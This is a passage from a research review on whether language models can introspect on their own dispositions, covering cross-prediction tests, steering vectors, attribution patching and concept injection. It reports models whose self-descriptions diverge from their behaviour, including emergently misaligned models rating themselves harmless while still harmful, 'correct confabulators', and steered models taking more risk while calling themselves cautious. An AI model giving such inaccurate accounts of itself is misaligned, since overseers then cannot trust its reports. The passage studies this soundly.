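They suggest that models adopt separate "self-aware personas" for different subjects instead of developing a unified awareness. But risky bets and insecure code are different things to report, so the vectors would also differ if the model had one general way of reporting on itself and each vector supplied only the content.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to preference weights. A vector that strengthens "risk" everywhere could explain a general liking for risk, but a model needs different preferences for Macbeth than for Jason Bourne. Wang and colleagues found that one fixed vector could make a model take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, so a constant addition's effects can depend on the text. However, keeping the preferences of a hundred characters separate is much more demanding than responding to one trigger.

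### Behaviour without a description

The same trigger experiment shows that models can learn a behaviour without learning to describe it. Wang and colleagues' models learned almost perfectly when to take risks, but they were worse than the original model at reporting that their behaviour depended on a trigger. This was true of both the adapters and the steering vectors.

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, using ordinary recipe requests that never mentioned the ban. The model left out all five ingredients for about 90% of test dishes, up from 4% before fine-tuning. But when asked to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use and it would avoid, it named an average of only 0.16 banned ingredients, down from 0.48. A version trained by rewarding recipes without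 the ingredients named 0.07.

If fine-tuning reliably stored a description with the behaviour, these numbers should have risen. But the model had to write "garlic" to report that it avoided garlic, and the training had discouraged it from writing that word. Even when asked what a professional chef would use, it mentioned any of the banned ingredients for only 36% of dishes, or 14% with the reward, down from 93% before training. The training may have suppressed the words needed for the report.

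Adding twenty examples that named all five banned ingredients to the fine-tuning data didn't restore the reports. Yet when Agarwal asked the model which ingredients it would personally use, its answers predicted whether it would leave out each banned ingredient with 87.8% accuracy. Always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient would have been 77.4% accurate. The model could list what it would cook with but not state the rule, which is easier to explain by self-simulation than by a stored description of the rule.

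Atkinson and colleagues avoided the problem of suppressed words by using preference weights. Two of their smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, chose well by the end of training but gave reports that correlated negatively with their learned weights. So fine-tuning doesn't automatically produce a correct description, though it could still have produced one in the largest model. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that some of their accurate models might be "correct confabulators", whose reports are right but don't come from the process they describe.

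### When behaviour and description change separately

If a model's description of its behaviour is separate from its disposition to behave that way, further training might change one and leave the other mostly intact. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) may provide an example.

Researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which made the models harmful in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They then trained the same models on correct answers to reverse this. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' responses were and asked the models to rate their own harmfulness, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

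The models' self-ratings averaged .62 after training on the wrong answers and .14 after further training on the correct ones. Their measured harmfulness fell less, from an average of .71 to .43. In the largest model, harmfulness fell from .80 to .18, so its self-rating and behaviour improved together. The averages imply that harmfulness in the two smaller models fell only from about .67 to .55, although their self-ratings can't have averaged more than .21 after training on the correct answers.

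A stored description would explain this well. Training on correct answers could have taught the smaller models to call themselves harmless again without removing much of the harmful behaviour. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that the models may have learned their self-descriptions this way, but emphasise that self-ratings and harmfulness were strongly correlated (.79) across all their models.

The gap is harder to interpret because they counted only the most harmful of ten responses to each prompt. A model that gave nine harmless responses and one terrible one would get a high score, but it could fairly describe itself as mostly harmless. Comparing the self-ratings with the average harmfulness of the responses would show whether the smaller models had misdescribed themselves.

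### Retraining GPT-4o on Claude's answers

Binder and colleagues made an early attempt to test whether a model's self-reports follow a change in its behaviour. They took a GPT-4o model that they had already trained to predict properties of its own answers and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This second round of training included prompts and answers but no questions about what the model would do.

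The fine-tuning also changed GPT-4o's answers to prompts that were not in the data. In Binder and colleagues' illustration, a model that used to continue a list of countries with "Somalia" now continues it with "China". If it is asked for the second letter of its answer, "h" would match its new behaviour and "o" its old one.

On prompts where the behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. The results were similar for GPT-4 but weaker for GPT-3.5.

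A model that had only memorised facts about itself in the first round of training should have kept predicting its old answers. The second round could have stored new descriptions, but they would have had to include the right letter or other property for many prompts that weren't in that round's training data. It is much more likely that the model computed its new answer, or something close to it, while making the prediction.

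The predictions were still poor. At least 43% of them matched neither the new behaviour nor the old, going by the sum of the two percentages. The new answers might also have been easier to guess, for example if more of them shared a second letter. One could measure how much of the difference was due to this by scoring the predictions GPT-4o made before the second round against both sets of answers.

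Binder and colleagues call the result indirect evidence for introspection, since another model trained on the same answers probably wouldn't change in the same way. They didn't train another model to check this. Self-simulation would also explain the result, and so would the model just answering the original question and reading off a letter.

A stored description was never likely to explain predictions about thousands of separate answers. It explains a report such as "I am risk-seeking" much better, because that report is one short statement about many answers. The experiment therefore excludes stored descriptions where they were least plausible, but they could still explain reports on most of the dispositions that developers want to ask about.

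### Why native dispositions are harder to explain

Plunkett and colleagues' models became better at reporting native weights, such as how much Jean Valjean cares about sugar in his cereal. Neither round of fine-tuning contained anything about Valjean or cereal, so the models could not have stored a description of that preference directly from either round.

The model could have acquired the description in its original training, with the report training only teaching the model to retrieve it. But the original training data presumably contained many statements about what people like in cereal and very few about how GPT-4o would choose for Jean Valjean. The description would then be mostly general knowledge about people, which is a different explanation from a stored description of the model's own behaviour.

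The account therefore best explains the models' moderately accurate reports of instilled weights before report training. It explains the later improvement less well, even for instilled weights, because accuracy also rose for characters that the report training left out. Explaining that rise requires the further assumption that the model learned a general way to retrieve descriptions it had already stored. Even with that assumption, it is unclear what description the model could have retrieved for its native weights.

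*Introspection Adapters* found higher reporting rates for newly instilled behaviours than for older ones. This fits this account but doesn't clearly support it, because the adapter's training had discouraged reports of the older behaviours.

### Changing the disposition directly

More fine-tuning can't establish whether a model is introspecting or repeating a stored description, because any data that changes the behaviour might also change the description. Blandfort and Pawar found that even training on reports alone can shift the behaviour. Experimenters need to change the disposition in a way that couldn't plausibly produce a matching report except through introspection. Lindsey tried to do this for passing states with concept injection.

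For preference weights, researchers could start with a model that has learned that Jason Bourne dislikes noise and reports a weight of −100. They would find the part of the model's internal activity that makes noise count against a machine in its choices, and reverse that effect without any training. After checking that the model now chooses noisier machines for Bourne and that its other preferences haven't changed, they would ask for the weights in a new conversation, with the reversal still in place.

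If the model still reported −100 after the experimenters reversed the effect, it would be repeating a stored description that no longer fitted its behaviour. If it reported something near +100, the report would depend on whatever they had changed. The experimenters could also halve the effect. A report that depends on the strength of the preference should then move to about −50, while a damaged description would be more likely to produce an invalid or erratic answer.

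The main difficulty is making the change precise enough. If the preference and its description use the same part of the network, reversing one will reverse the other. Experimenters could reduce this risk by looking for a change that affects the choice only at a late stage, after the model has combined the attribute with its weight. But the report might draw on an earlier stage of the same process, in which case it would stay at −100 even though the model hadn't stored a separate description. Experimenters would have to repeat the test at several stages before treating an unchanged report as evidence of bypassing.

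An easier test needs no access to the network's internals. After training a model on risky bets with money, experimenters could measure its choices in many other areas and look for those where it unexpectedly stayed cautious. They would then ask the model how it behaves in each area. If it relied on a general stored description, it would call itself risk-seeking in all of them. A model that correctly reported the exceptions would need some other source of information, although that source could still be self-simulation.

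## Whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider can

If a model has inside information about its own behaviour, it should predict that behaviour better than a model that has only learned about it from outside. Cross-prediction tests this by training a second model on the first model's behaviour and comparing how well the two predict it. This is a stricter test than using a second model without that training, or human observers who have read a short description, because the trained model can learn from the first model's recorded behaviour.

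### How cross-prediction works

Binder and colleagues introduced the method for predictions about single answers. They mention a similar comparison from 2022, on whether models know which questions they can answer, with mixed but mostly positive results. Their own test goes like this:

1. Choose two models of similar ability that often answer differently. One is the target and the other is the outsider.
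2. Train the target to predict properties of its own answers, such as whether its output would be an even number.
3. Record the target's answers again, because the training will have changed some of them.
4. Train the outsider to predict these answers, using the same number and mix of examples that the target had.
5. Test both models on datasets that neither saw in training, and score both against what the target really does.
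6. Swap the roles and repeat.

Step 3 slightly favours the outsider, because the outsider learns from the behaviour that the test will use, whereas the target learned from how it behaved before the training.

Most explanations other than introspection predict that an outsider will do as well as the target model. Both models can use cues in the wording equally well and learn the same reporting template from the same examples. If they were trained on much the same text, they also have the same general knowledge of language models. A stored description of the target's behaviour gives it an advantage only if it acquired the description before the experiment, because the experiment's training examples teach both models the same facts.

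Self-simulation and introspection both predict that a model will predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In the case of self-simulation, this is because only the model itself can run its own behaviour internally. Better self-prediction therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations. Equal accuracy can also be uninformative, because if the question gives the answer away, both models will do well whether or not the first knows anything about itself.

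### The first results

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. GPT-4o is the more capable model, so a lack of general ability doesn't explain why it predicted Llama's answers less accurately than Llama did.

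Testing in both directions makes it possible to separate a model's advantage on itself from its general skill. Let a(i, j) be the accuracy of model i when it predicts model j. If a predictor's skill and a target's predictability each add a fixed amount to the score, both cancel out in

s = ½ [a(1, 1) + a(2, 2) − a(1, 2) − a(2, 1)]

and only the advantage of predicting oneself is left. For Llama and GPT-4o, s is ½ (48.5 + 49.4 − 36.6 − 31.8), or about 15 percentage points. For GPT-3.5, Binder and colleagues found an advantage of only 0.8 points.

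The researchers also tested more ordinary explanations for a model's advantage in predicting itself. GPT-4o might have needed more examples to learn about Llama, but its accuracy hardly rose after 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2%. Training might also have made the target model's answers more predictable, but the advantage remained on prompts chosen so that its answers were about as varied as before training.

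The target model might also have known more about itself before training. Binder and colleagues reply that models predicted themselves poorly before training, though this was partly because of refusals. A better reply is that training improved self-prediction much more than prediction of another model, although a model that already knew more about itself could also learn to predict itself faster.

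The advantage disappeared when the question was about sycophancy. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether the target would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. Perhaps models tend to abandon answers to hard questions, and GPT-4o could judge the difficulty as well as Llama could. This matters because developers have more use for reports about sycophancy than for reports about even numbers.

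### One pair of models, two results

Two later studies tested the same pair of smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and reached opposite conclusions.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave the models multiple-choice exam questions with a planted hint. (The Li who led the morality-axis experiments is someone else.) Qwen's hint was "The answer is B", or the same sentence with another letter. Llama's hint gave the answer to a "previous, unrelated question". The researchers chose the wording so that the hint changed each model's answer about half the time.

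The predictor saw the question and the hint, and had to predict whether and how the target's answer would change without it. A prediction was fully correct if it was right about both whether the answer would change and which letter the target would choose. The table gives the scores out of 100. The last column is an F1 score that weights "changed" and "unchanged" equally.

| Target | Predictor | Fully correct | Right letter | Changed or not |
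|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.4 | 90.6 | 87.0 |
| Qwen | Llama | 58.1 | 71.6 | 70.5 |
| Llama | Llama | 63.8 | 75.3 | 74.2 |
| Llama | Qwen | 56.7 | 67.8 | 71.3 |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. For fully correct predictions, s is about 16 points, similar to the value for Llama and GPT-4o.

Some of this advantage needs very little self-knowledge. The letter that the target would choose without the hint is its answer to the exam question, so a model can find it by ignoring the hint and answering the question again. Predicting whether the hint would sway the target is closer to a test of knowledge about its dispositions. When Llama was the target, its advantage was only about 3 points on this prediction, compared with 7.5 on the letter. Qwen's advantage was large on both.

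*Would this change your answer?* used a much wider range of questions, generated by an automated procedure called CHIVE. Claude Opus, a model from Anthropic, read a smaller model's replies to real users, picked out odd behaviour and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a short piece of code containing a function with parameters called "max" and "min". It misstated the range of numbers the function could return in 26 of 30 replies. When Claude Opus renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

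Each such experiment provides a yes-or-no question about whether an edit would change the behaviour. The answer is yes if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15 points.

The researchers trained Qwen and Llama on questions about themselves and about each other, using 23,944 examples and the same training settings in every case. They then tested the models on about 1,400 to 1,500 new questions per target. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it.

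Training on these questions also improved Qwen's predictions in cases the training never covered. Before training, Qwen almost always predicted that removing a hint would change its answer, whether or not it would. Afterwards, in judgements of quarrels posted on Reddit, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the user's opinion had swayed it and 9% of those where it hadn't. On exam questions with hints, the figures were 83% and 53%. Such transfer might suggest introspection, but Claude Opus 4.8, given the same conversations and no training on Qwen, did about as well. Averaged over the Reddit and exam cases, Qwen was right about 76% of the time and Opus about 80%.

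The paper offers two guesses about why its result differs from that of Li and colleagues. A model's advantage in predicting itself may be fragile. Or a model may benefit from inside information only after it has learned how the target generally behaves, which takes longer when the questions are more varied. If the second guess is right, the advantage should appear with more training data. Training on several amounts of data and comparing self-prediction with outside prediction at each amount would test this.

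The design of the CHIVE test would also help an outsider more. Both predictors saw the target's actual reply before they answered, so the outsider already had half of what it needed. In the hint test, the outsider had to predict the target's answers both with and without the hint. The two comparisons also covered different questions, since the CHIVE researchers did not compare self-trained and cross-trained models on hints.

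The length of the target's answers may matter most. Models have predicted themselves better than an outsider could when the answer was a letter, a number or a few words, which a single forward pass can largely compute. They had no advantage when the behaviour was a long reply or a reaction to a user's challenge. Self-simulation would explain this pattern, and a researcher could test that explanation by repeating the hint experiment but requiring the target to write a paragraph of reasoning before choosing a letter. If the self-advantage shrank, self-simulation would be its most likely source.

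Changes in behaviour during the CHIVE training don't seem to explain the tie. When the researchers retrained Qwen with a penalty that kept its behaviour almost unchanged, its predictions got no better.

### The outsider most like the target

Llama and GPT-4o were trained differently by different developers. A critic can therefore say that Llama predicted itself well because no model is more like it, and that GPT-4o predicted Llama badly only because the two models are so different. Testing in both directions doesn't answer this criticism, because the difference lowers both cross-prediction scores and so makes s larger.

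In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) designed an experiment to address this objection. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including close relatives such as copies of OLMo 2 that had started training from different random numbers.

For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured which sentence the model was more likely to produce:

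Δ = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The researchers also asked the model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. If models can consult their own probabilities, model A's answers should match A's own probabilities more closely than they match model B's, even when B is very similar to A. They measured similarity by correlating the two models' values of Δ. Their main analysis used 294 sentence pairs on which at least some models disagreed.

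Models' answers correlated only weakly, never above .25, with their own or other models' probabilities. On average, a model's answers agreed with its own probabilities no better than with those of closely related models, and only .03 better than with those of unrelated models. The researchers used a regression to control for similarity between models, and found no extra advantage from comparing a model's answers with its own probabilities. They got the same result when models had to choose the next word in Wikipedia articles, news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

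That regression tests for an advantage that introspection need not produce. Suppose the probabilities of models A and B correlate at .64, and A answers by consulting its own probabilities imperfectly, so that its answers correlate at .25 with them. If the errors are random, A's answers should correlate at about .25 × .64 = .16 with B's probabilities. The agreement falls in proportion to the similarity, so once the regression controls for similarity, no further advantage remains, even though A is introspecting.

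Other results in the same experiment do count against introspection. Suppose A's answers come from a general knowledge of grammar that shapes both models' probabilities equally. A's answers should then correlate equally with both models' probabilities, at .20 for instance, even though A is much more similar to itself than to B. A's agreement with itself would therefore fall below the trend for the other pairs. Song and colleagues found this pattern in the grammar test. For a given level of similarity, models agreed with unrelated models, and with members of their own family, about .05 better than they agreed with themselves. Part of that gap could come from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship.

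Song and colleagues had not trained any of these models to describe themselves, so their experiment doesn't refute the claim that training can bring out an ability. They accept that the fine-tuning might explain the difference, but point out that Binder and colleagues did not control for similarity.

Some of Li and colleagues' own results support the objection. In another experiment, they fed a direction from the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B into a predictor model as if it were a word, and the predictor had to describe what kind of text activates that direction. The trained Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100, its predecessor Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. With Gemma 2 9B as the target, Gemma scored 43.5 on itself, while a version of Gemma with further training to follow instructions scored 57.1. Models related to the target had an advantage, but the target itself did no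 better than they did.

### A nearly identical outsider

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) give the best reply to the similarity objection in *Introspective Coupling*, although they ran the experiment for a different reason. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its exam answers would change without a hint, and used a penalty to keep its answers close to the original ones. Its answers still drifted on some questions. To check that the new behaviour had not simply become easier to predict, they trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the drifted model's answers and explanations.

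This outsider had the same design and starting weights as the target, and its training also pushed it to behave like the target. It still predicted the target correctly only 78.5% of the time, while the target predicted itself correctly 88% of the time, a gap that differences between model families can't explain.

Comparing a model with a nearly identical outsider is most informative on questions where the two behave differently, because on the others a description of one fits both. Guo and colleagues compared the drifted model with the original in this way. All the correct explanations in the training described the original. Yet when the two models' behaviour called for different explanations and the drifted model's prediction matched one of them, it usually matched the drifted model's own current behaviour. It did so in 79% of such cases for exam hints, 82% for the Reddit quarrels and 63%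 for whether it would refuse a request. The figure was lowest for refusals, where the drifted model writes a full reply, which again fits self-simulation.

No experiment could meet the objection that even this copy is slightly less like the target than the target is like itself, because that is true of any outsider. The objection is also no longer an alternative to privileged access. If a model describes its behaviour accurately because it has the workings that produce the behaviour, and a close copy fails where its workings differ, then the model is using something that the copy lacks.

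If a close copy predicted the target's behaviour as accurately as the target did, that would also not prove that the target lacks self-knowledge. Someone might predict what their identical twin will order in a restaurant by deciding what they would order themselves. They might be right as often as the twin, but only because the two share the same tastes and each knows their own.

A twin who predicts the other twin's behaviour from their own may go wrong when the two differ, and models seem to have the same problem. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour while keeping Qwen's own behaviour fixed. The correct explanations for the two models agreed on only 53% of questions. Even when every training example described Llama, Qwen's predictions matched Qwen better than Llama.

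An outsider in a cross-prediction test may therefore score badly because it keeps describing itself, in which case its low score doesn't show that the information about the target was inaccessible to it. Binder and colleagues' questions made this mistake more likely, because they addressed the outsider as "you" while asking about the other model's behaviour. Binder and colleagues expected tens of thousands of examples to correct any confusion. Guo and colleagues' result makes that less certain, although their penalty kept Qwen close to its own behaviour and may have strengthened the effect.

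### Borrowed explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compares models' explanations instead of their predictions. Its 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted, with and without the explanation, how the first model would answer about a similar patient who differed in at most two features.

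The study measures how much of the possible improvement an explanation brings:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is .05 / .20, or 25%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer to the same question. The models' own explanations were consistently more helpful, even when the other model was stronger. They conclude that models have some privileged access to how they decide.

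The swap shows that the models' explanations are not interchangeable, as they would be if all models gave the same plausible reasons. Suppose two models both diagnose heart disease, one because of the patient's age and the other because of chest pain. An explanation that mentions age will help someone predict the first model's diagnosis of a younger patient, but not the second's.

But the outsiders in this experiment had much less information about the target than those in cross-prediction, because nobody had trained them on the target's answers. The similarity objection also applies here. A model that has learned that age matters for heart disease will probably weigh age in its diagnoses and also write that age matters, without observing how it decided. A stricter test would show the outsider a few hundred of the target's diagnoses and ask it to explain the target's next one.

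The explanations also led all five predictors to the wrong answer in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, contrary to that principle.

*Would this change your answer?* ran a similar test on real conversations and found that explanations from untrained models didn't help others predict them. After training, the explanations helped weak predictors, but they misled strong ones because they were specific and confident but often wrong. The paper suggests that the results differ because a patient profile has a handful of features, one of which usually matters, whereas a long conversation contains many possible causes of an odd reply.

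### Making the comparison fair

A model's advantage in predicting itself means little unless the outsider has had as much information. An outsider's advantage also needs checking, because the outsider may be better at analysing the evidence. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own past behaviour, the models' predictions correlated .19 with the results, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records correlated .28. Fine-tuning the target and the outsider on equal amounts of data allows a better comparison, provided that researchers continue until the outsider stops improving. In Li and colleagues' experiment with directions in hidden states, Llama reached 71% of its final score with under 1% of the data, while Qwen had reached only 35% of its own. Stopping the training early would therefore have exaggerated the gap between them.

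Equal ability is harder to arrange, because a generally capable model can still be at a disadvantage in a particular test. Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9 at describing directions in the hidden states of a smaller Llama model. The 70B model's own hidden states are longer lists of numbers, so it needed an extra layer to convert one format into the other. When the researchers trained that layer beforehand, the score rose to 74.1, so most of the shortfall had come from the conversion.

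Instilled preferences would allow a much closer match between the model and the outsider. An experimenter could take two copies of one model and train them on the same hundred characters, with different random preference weights for each copy. The second copy would also train on the first copy's choices, clearly labelled as such, until it could predict new ones as reliably as the first copy makes them. The experimenter would then train both copies to report the first copy's weights for half of the characters and test them on the other half.

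The copies would have the same abilities and general knowledge, and both would have the information needed to work out the weights. If the first copy still gave better reports, the most likely reason would be that it acts on those preferences while the second copy only knows about them. The experimenter would also have to check whether the second copy's mistakes leaned towards its own weights. If they did, it would have been confusing itself with the other model, and the test would need clearer labels before anyone could interpret the gap.

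## Whether report and behaviour share internal computation

Two models might both correctly report that they weigh price at −80 when they choose a hotel. One may get the number from the computation that makes it reject expensive rooms, while the other repeats a description it happened to store during training. They give the same answers, so we can't tell them apart by accuracy. Comparing their reports with an outsider's predictions may not help either, because a stored description can also contain information the outsider lacks.

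Researchers can look inside the network to find out which parts affect the model's choice and which affect its report. If the parts are different, the model has probably stored a description of its behaviour separately. If they are the same, the choice and the report at least have a common source.

### Good choices before good reports

For this comparison, Atkinson and colleagues used two versions of Qwen3-32B that both chose well but differed in how accurately they described their choices. Both came from the run in which accurate reports emerged without any training on reports. The early version, from step 1,000, scored .82 for its choices and .25 for its reports, while the late version, from step 3,000, scored .92 and .83.

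The model had described its original, common-sense preferences moderately well. Its accuracy collapsed as it learned the random preferences, then recovered. The collapse was much milder when Atkinson and colleagues let the model reason in writing before reporting, although they tried this on only one run. Early in this training, the model therefore seems to have had enough information for a reasonably accurate report but been unable to use it in an immediate answer. It may have worked through imagined choices in writing, which would be a slow form of self-simulation.

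The training did not reliably produce accurate reports. Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 combinations of training settings for the 32B model and chose one partly because it gave accurate reports. They also repeated the experiment on two sizes of Gemma 4. Some runs of the larger model produced both good choices and accurate reports, but in all other runs with good choices, the reports correlated .3 or less with the learned weights. Gemma's reports also did not lag behind its choices and then catch up.

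### Where the model keeps its preferences

Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, and fine-tuning had added a small adapter to each. Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapters one layer at a time, starting from the bottom of the network and then, in a separate test, from the top. They looked for the layer at which the choices and reports had lost half their match with the intended weights. This point came five or six layers earlier in the later, accurate version of the model than in the inaccurate one, so the preferences seem to have moved towards the start of the network. An accurate Gemma 4 model's preferences were also in early layers.

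Turning a preference into a number takes some processing. If the preference first appears near the end of the network, it can still influence the choice between "A" and "B", but too few layers may remain to turn it into a number such as "−80". Atkinson and colleagues suggest something like this, though they can't explain why the preferences move.

They tested the idea on Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers and whose self-reports were poor after ordinary training. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate. Training fewer adapters could have caused this improvement, so they also tried training only the later layers. The correlation between the reports and the learned weights was then about zero or negative. At least in this task, where the model stores a preference therefore affects whether it can report that preference.

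### Which parts matter for each task

Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of very small adapters. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character's preferences from the same data, but one was added to the early version of the 32B model and the other to the late version. They kept only pairs in which both models chose well but the correlation for their reports was below .3 for one model and above .9 for the other.

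Attribution patching estimates how much each part of a network matters without switching off every part in turn, which would take too long. The researchers turned up the whole adapter from off to on in seven steps. At each step, they calculated how sensitive the model's answer was to a slight change in each part's output, and multiplied this by the size of the output. Each part's score is the average of these products over the steps. They calculated one set of scores for the choice between "A" and "B" and another for the digits in the report.

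They compared the two sets with cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ is the score of part i for the choice and bᵢ is its score for the report. Suppose an adapter had only three parts, with scores of 8, 1 and 1 for the choice. If their scores for the report were 7, 2 and 0, the similarity would be .98, because the same part scores by far the highest for both tasks. If the report scores were 1, 1 and 8, the similarity would be .26.

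The average similarity was .34 for the accurate reporters and .08 for the inaccurate ones, with a 95% interval of .16 to .36 for the difference. In the accurate models, layer 38 mattered most for both the report and the choice. In the inaccurate models, layer 38 mattered most for the report and layer 49 for the choice. The difference in similarity was still .21 in ten pairs that the researchers picked at random, without requiring good choices or a contrast in reports.

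Attribution scores are only estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues checked them by intervening. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices (the tables of numbers that training adjusts) by their importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones and gave the model the other task. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than models that reported inaccurately to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is stronger evidence than the similarity scores because it shows that matrices chosen for their effect on decisions also produce much of the report.

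The method can't yet show whether a particular model's report is grounded. Accurate reporters' similarity scores had a standard deviation of .26, so an accurate reporter one standard deviation below its group's average scored the same as the average inaccurate reporter. An accurate reporter with low similarity might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", a model whose report is right but not grounded. The researchers also studied only small adapters and simple preferences over five attributes.

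Another weakness of the design is that all the accurate reporters used the late version of the model and all the inaccurate ones used the early version. The 32 pairs therefore repeat the same comparison between two stages of one training run, with different characters. Anything else that changed between those stages could also have changed the similarity. Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing 100 characters within the early version. They found that similarity was higher for characters whose preferences the model reported more accurately, but the correlation was only .197 (95% interval .006 to .375).

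### What a common source rules out

If the same parts of a model contribute to both its choices and its reports, this is evidence most clearly against the explanation that fine-tuning stored a description separately from the preference. In that case, the parts that matter for the choice should contribute little to the report. Shared parts are also evidence against a reporting template, which would not depend on how the model makes its choices. Even without this evidence, wording cues and general knowledge could not explain accurate reports of random preference weights.

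The model might use the same description, such as "Gregor Samsa dislikes noise", both to choose a washing machine and to report how much weight noise gets in the choice. For a developer, a shared description would be much better than one used only for the report, because changing it would change both the behaviour and the report. But it wouldn't show that the model observes itself deciding.

Self-simulation is also consistent with the results, including the shift to earlier layers, which leaves more of the network for producing the report. However, simulating one choice can't reveal five weights, so the results fit better with a model that reads the weights, or something close to them, before making a choice.

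### Risk-taking without fine-tuning

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, found much less in common between reports and behaviour in four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which they did not fine-tune. They added steering vectors to the models' hidden states and measured how much risk the models took in two games and how they answered two questionnaires. In the games, the models could turn over more cards or pump up a balloon further for a larger reward, at the risk of a loss. One questionnaire was about personality and the other was about willingness to take risks in areas such as investment.

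Kocielnik and colleagues obtained the vectors from four kinds of material and counted an effect only if it exceeded 3.5 standard deviations of the effects of random vectors. The table gives each kind's median effect in the same units.

| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
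| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from descriptions of a person changed what the models said about themselves but not what they did, and vectors from the models' own choices did the reverse. Only vectors from the game instructions affected both. Most of their effect on choices came from cues such as a preference for larger quantities, and only 32% of it remained when Kocielnik and colleagues removed these cues from the vectors.

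Kocielnik and colleagues also combined a vector that affects choices with one that affects answers, with opposite signs. The choices and answers then moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A model could therefore take more risks while describing itself as more cautious. They conclude that agreement between reports and behaviour is weak evidence of a common mechanism.

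The experiment was a demanding test of the self-reports, because the vectors from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. They may have made the model turn over more cards without making it fonder of risk in general. If so, the model was right not to change its answers about investments, and asking it how many cards it would turn over would have been a fairer test. Still, the result shows that these models have no strong general disposition towards risk behind both their answers and their choices.

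Fine-tuning may strengthen a weak link between report and behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained a vector only to make a model choose risky options, but it also changed how the model described itself. Kocielnik and colleagues cite similar fine-tuning results as a sign that training can strengthen the link, and in Qwen3-32B the parts shared by report and behaviour appeared only after long training on choices. Evidence from instilled preferences may therefore have little bearing on native dispositions, and nobody has yet shown that training on self-reports strengthens the link for those dispositions.

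### Injecting a concept

Lindsey tested whether a report depends on an internal state by changing the state directly. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject thoughts, added a pattern for a concept to their activations, and asked whether they detected an injected thought and what it was about. The pattern for "bread", for example, is the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread" minus the average for other words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. The standard Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

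The pattern for "bread" might make a model say "bread", but it has no obvious connection to the claim that somebody has injected a thought. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Morris and Plunkett therefore consider detection the strongest existing test against causal bypassing.

An injection could also make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey asked unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. In a similar check in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), a general shift towards "yes" fully explained small models' apparent detection, since the injection had the same effect on questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Training can produce real detection, however. Ferrara checked that his test could pick it up by running the test on a model trained to notice injections, which reached a d′ of 5.15 on patterns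 not used in its training.

### Detecting that something is unusual

Singh and colleagues object that in Lindsey's experiment, "someone changed my activations" is true on exactly the same trials as "something is unusual". They added trials in which they put "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt without changing the model's activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often labelled these trials as injections too.

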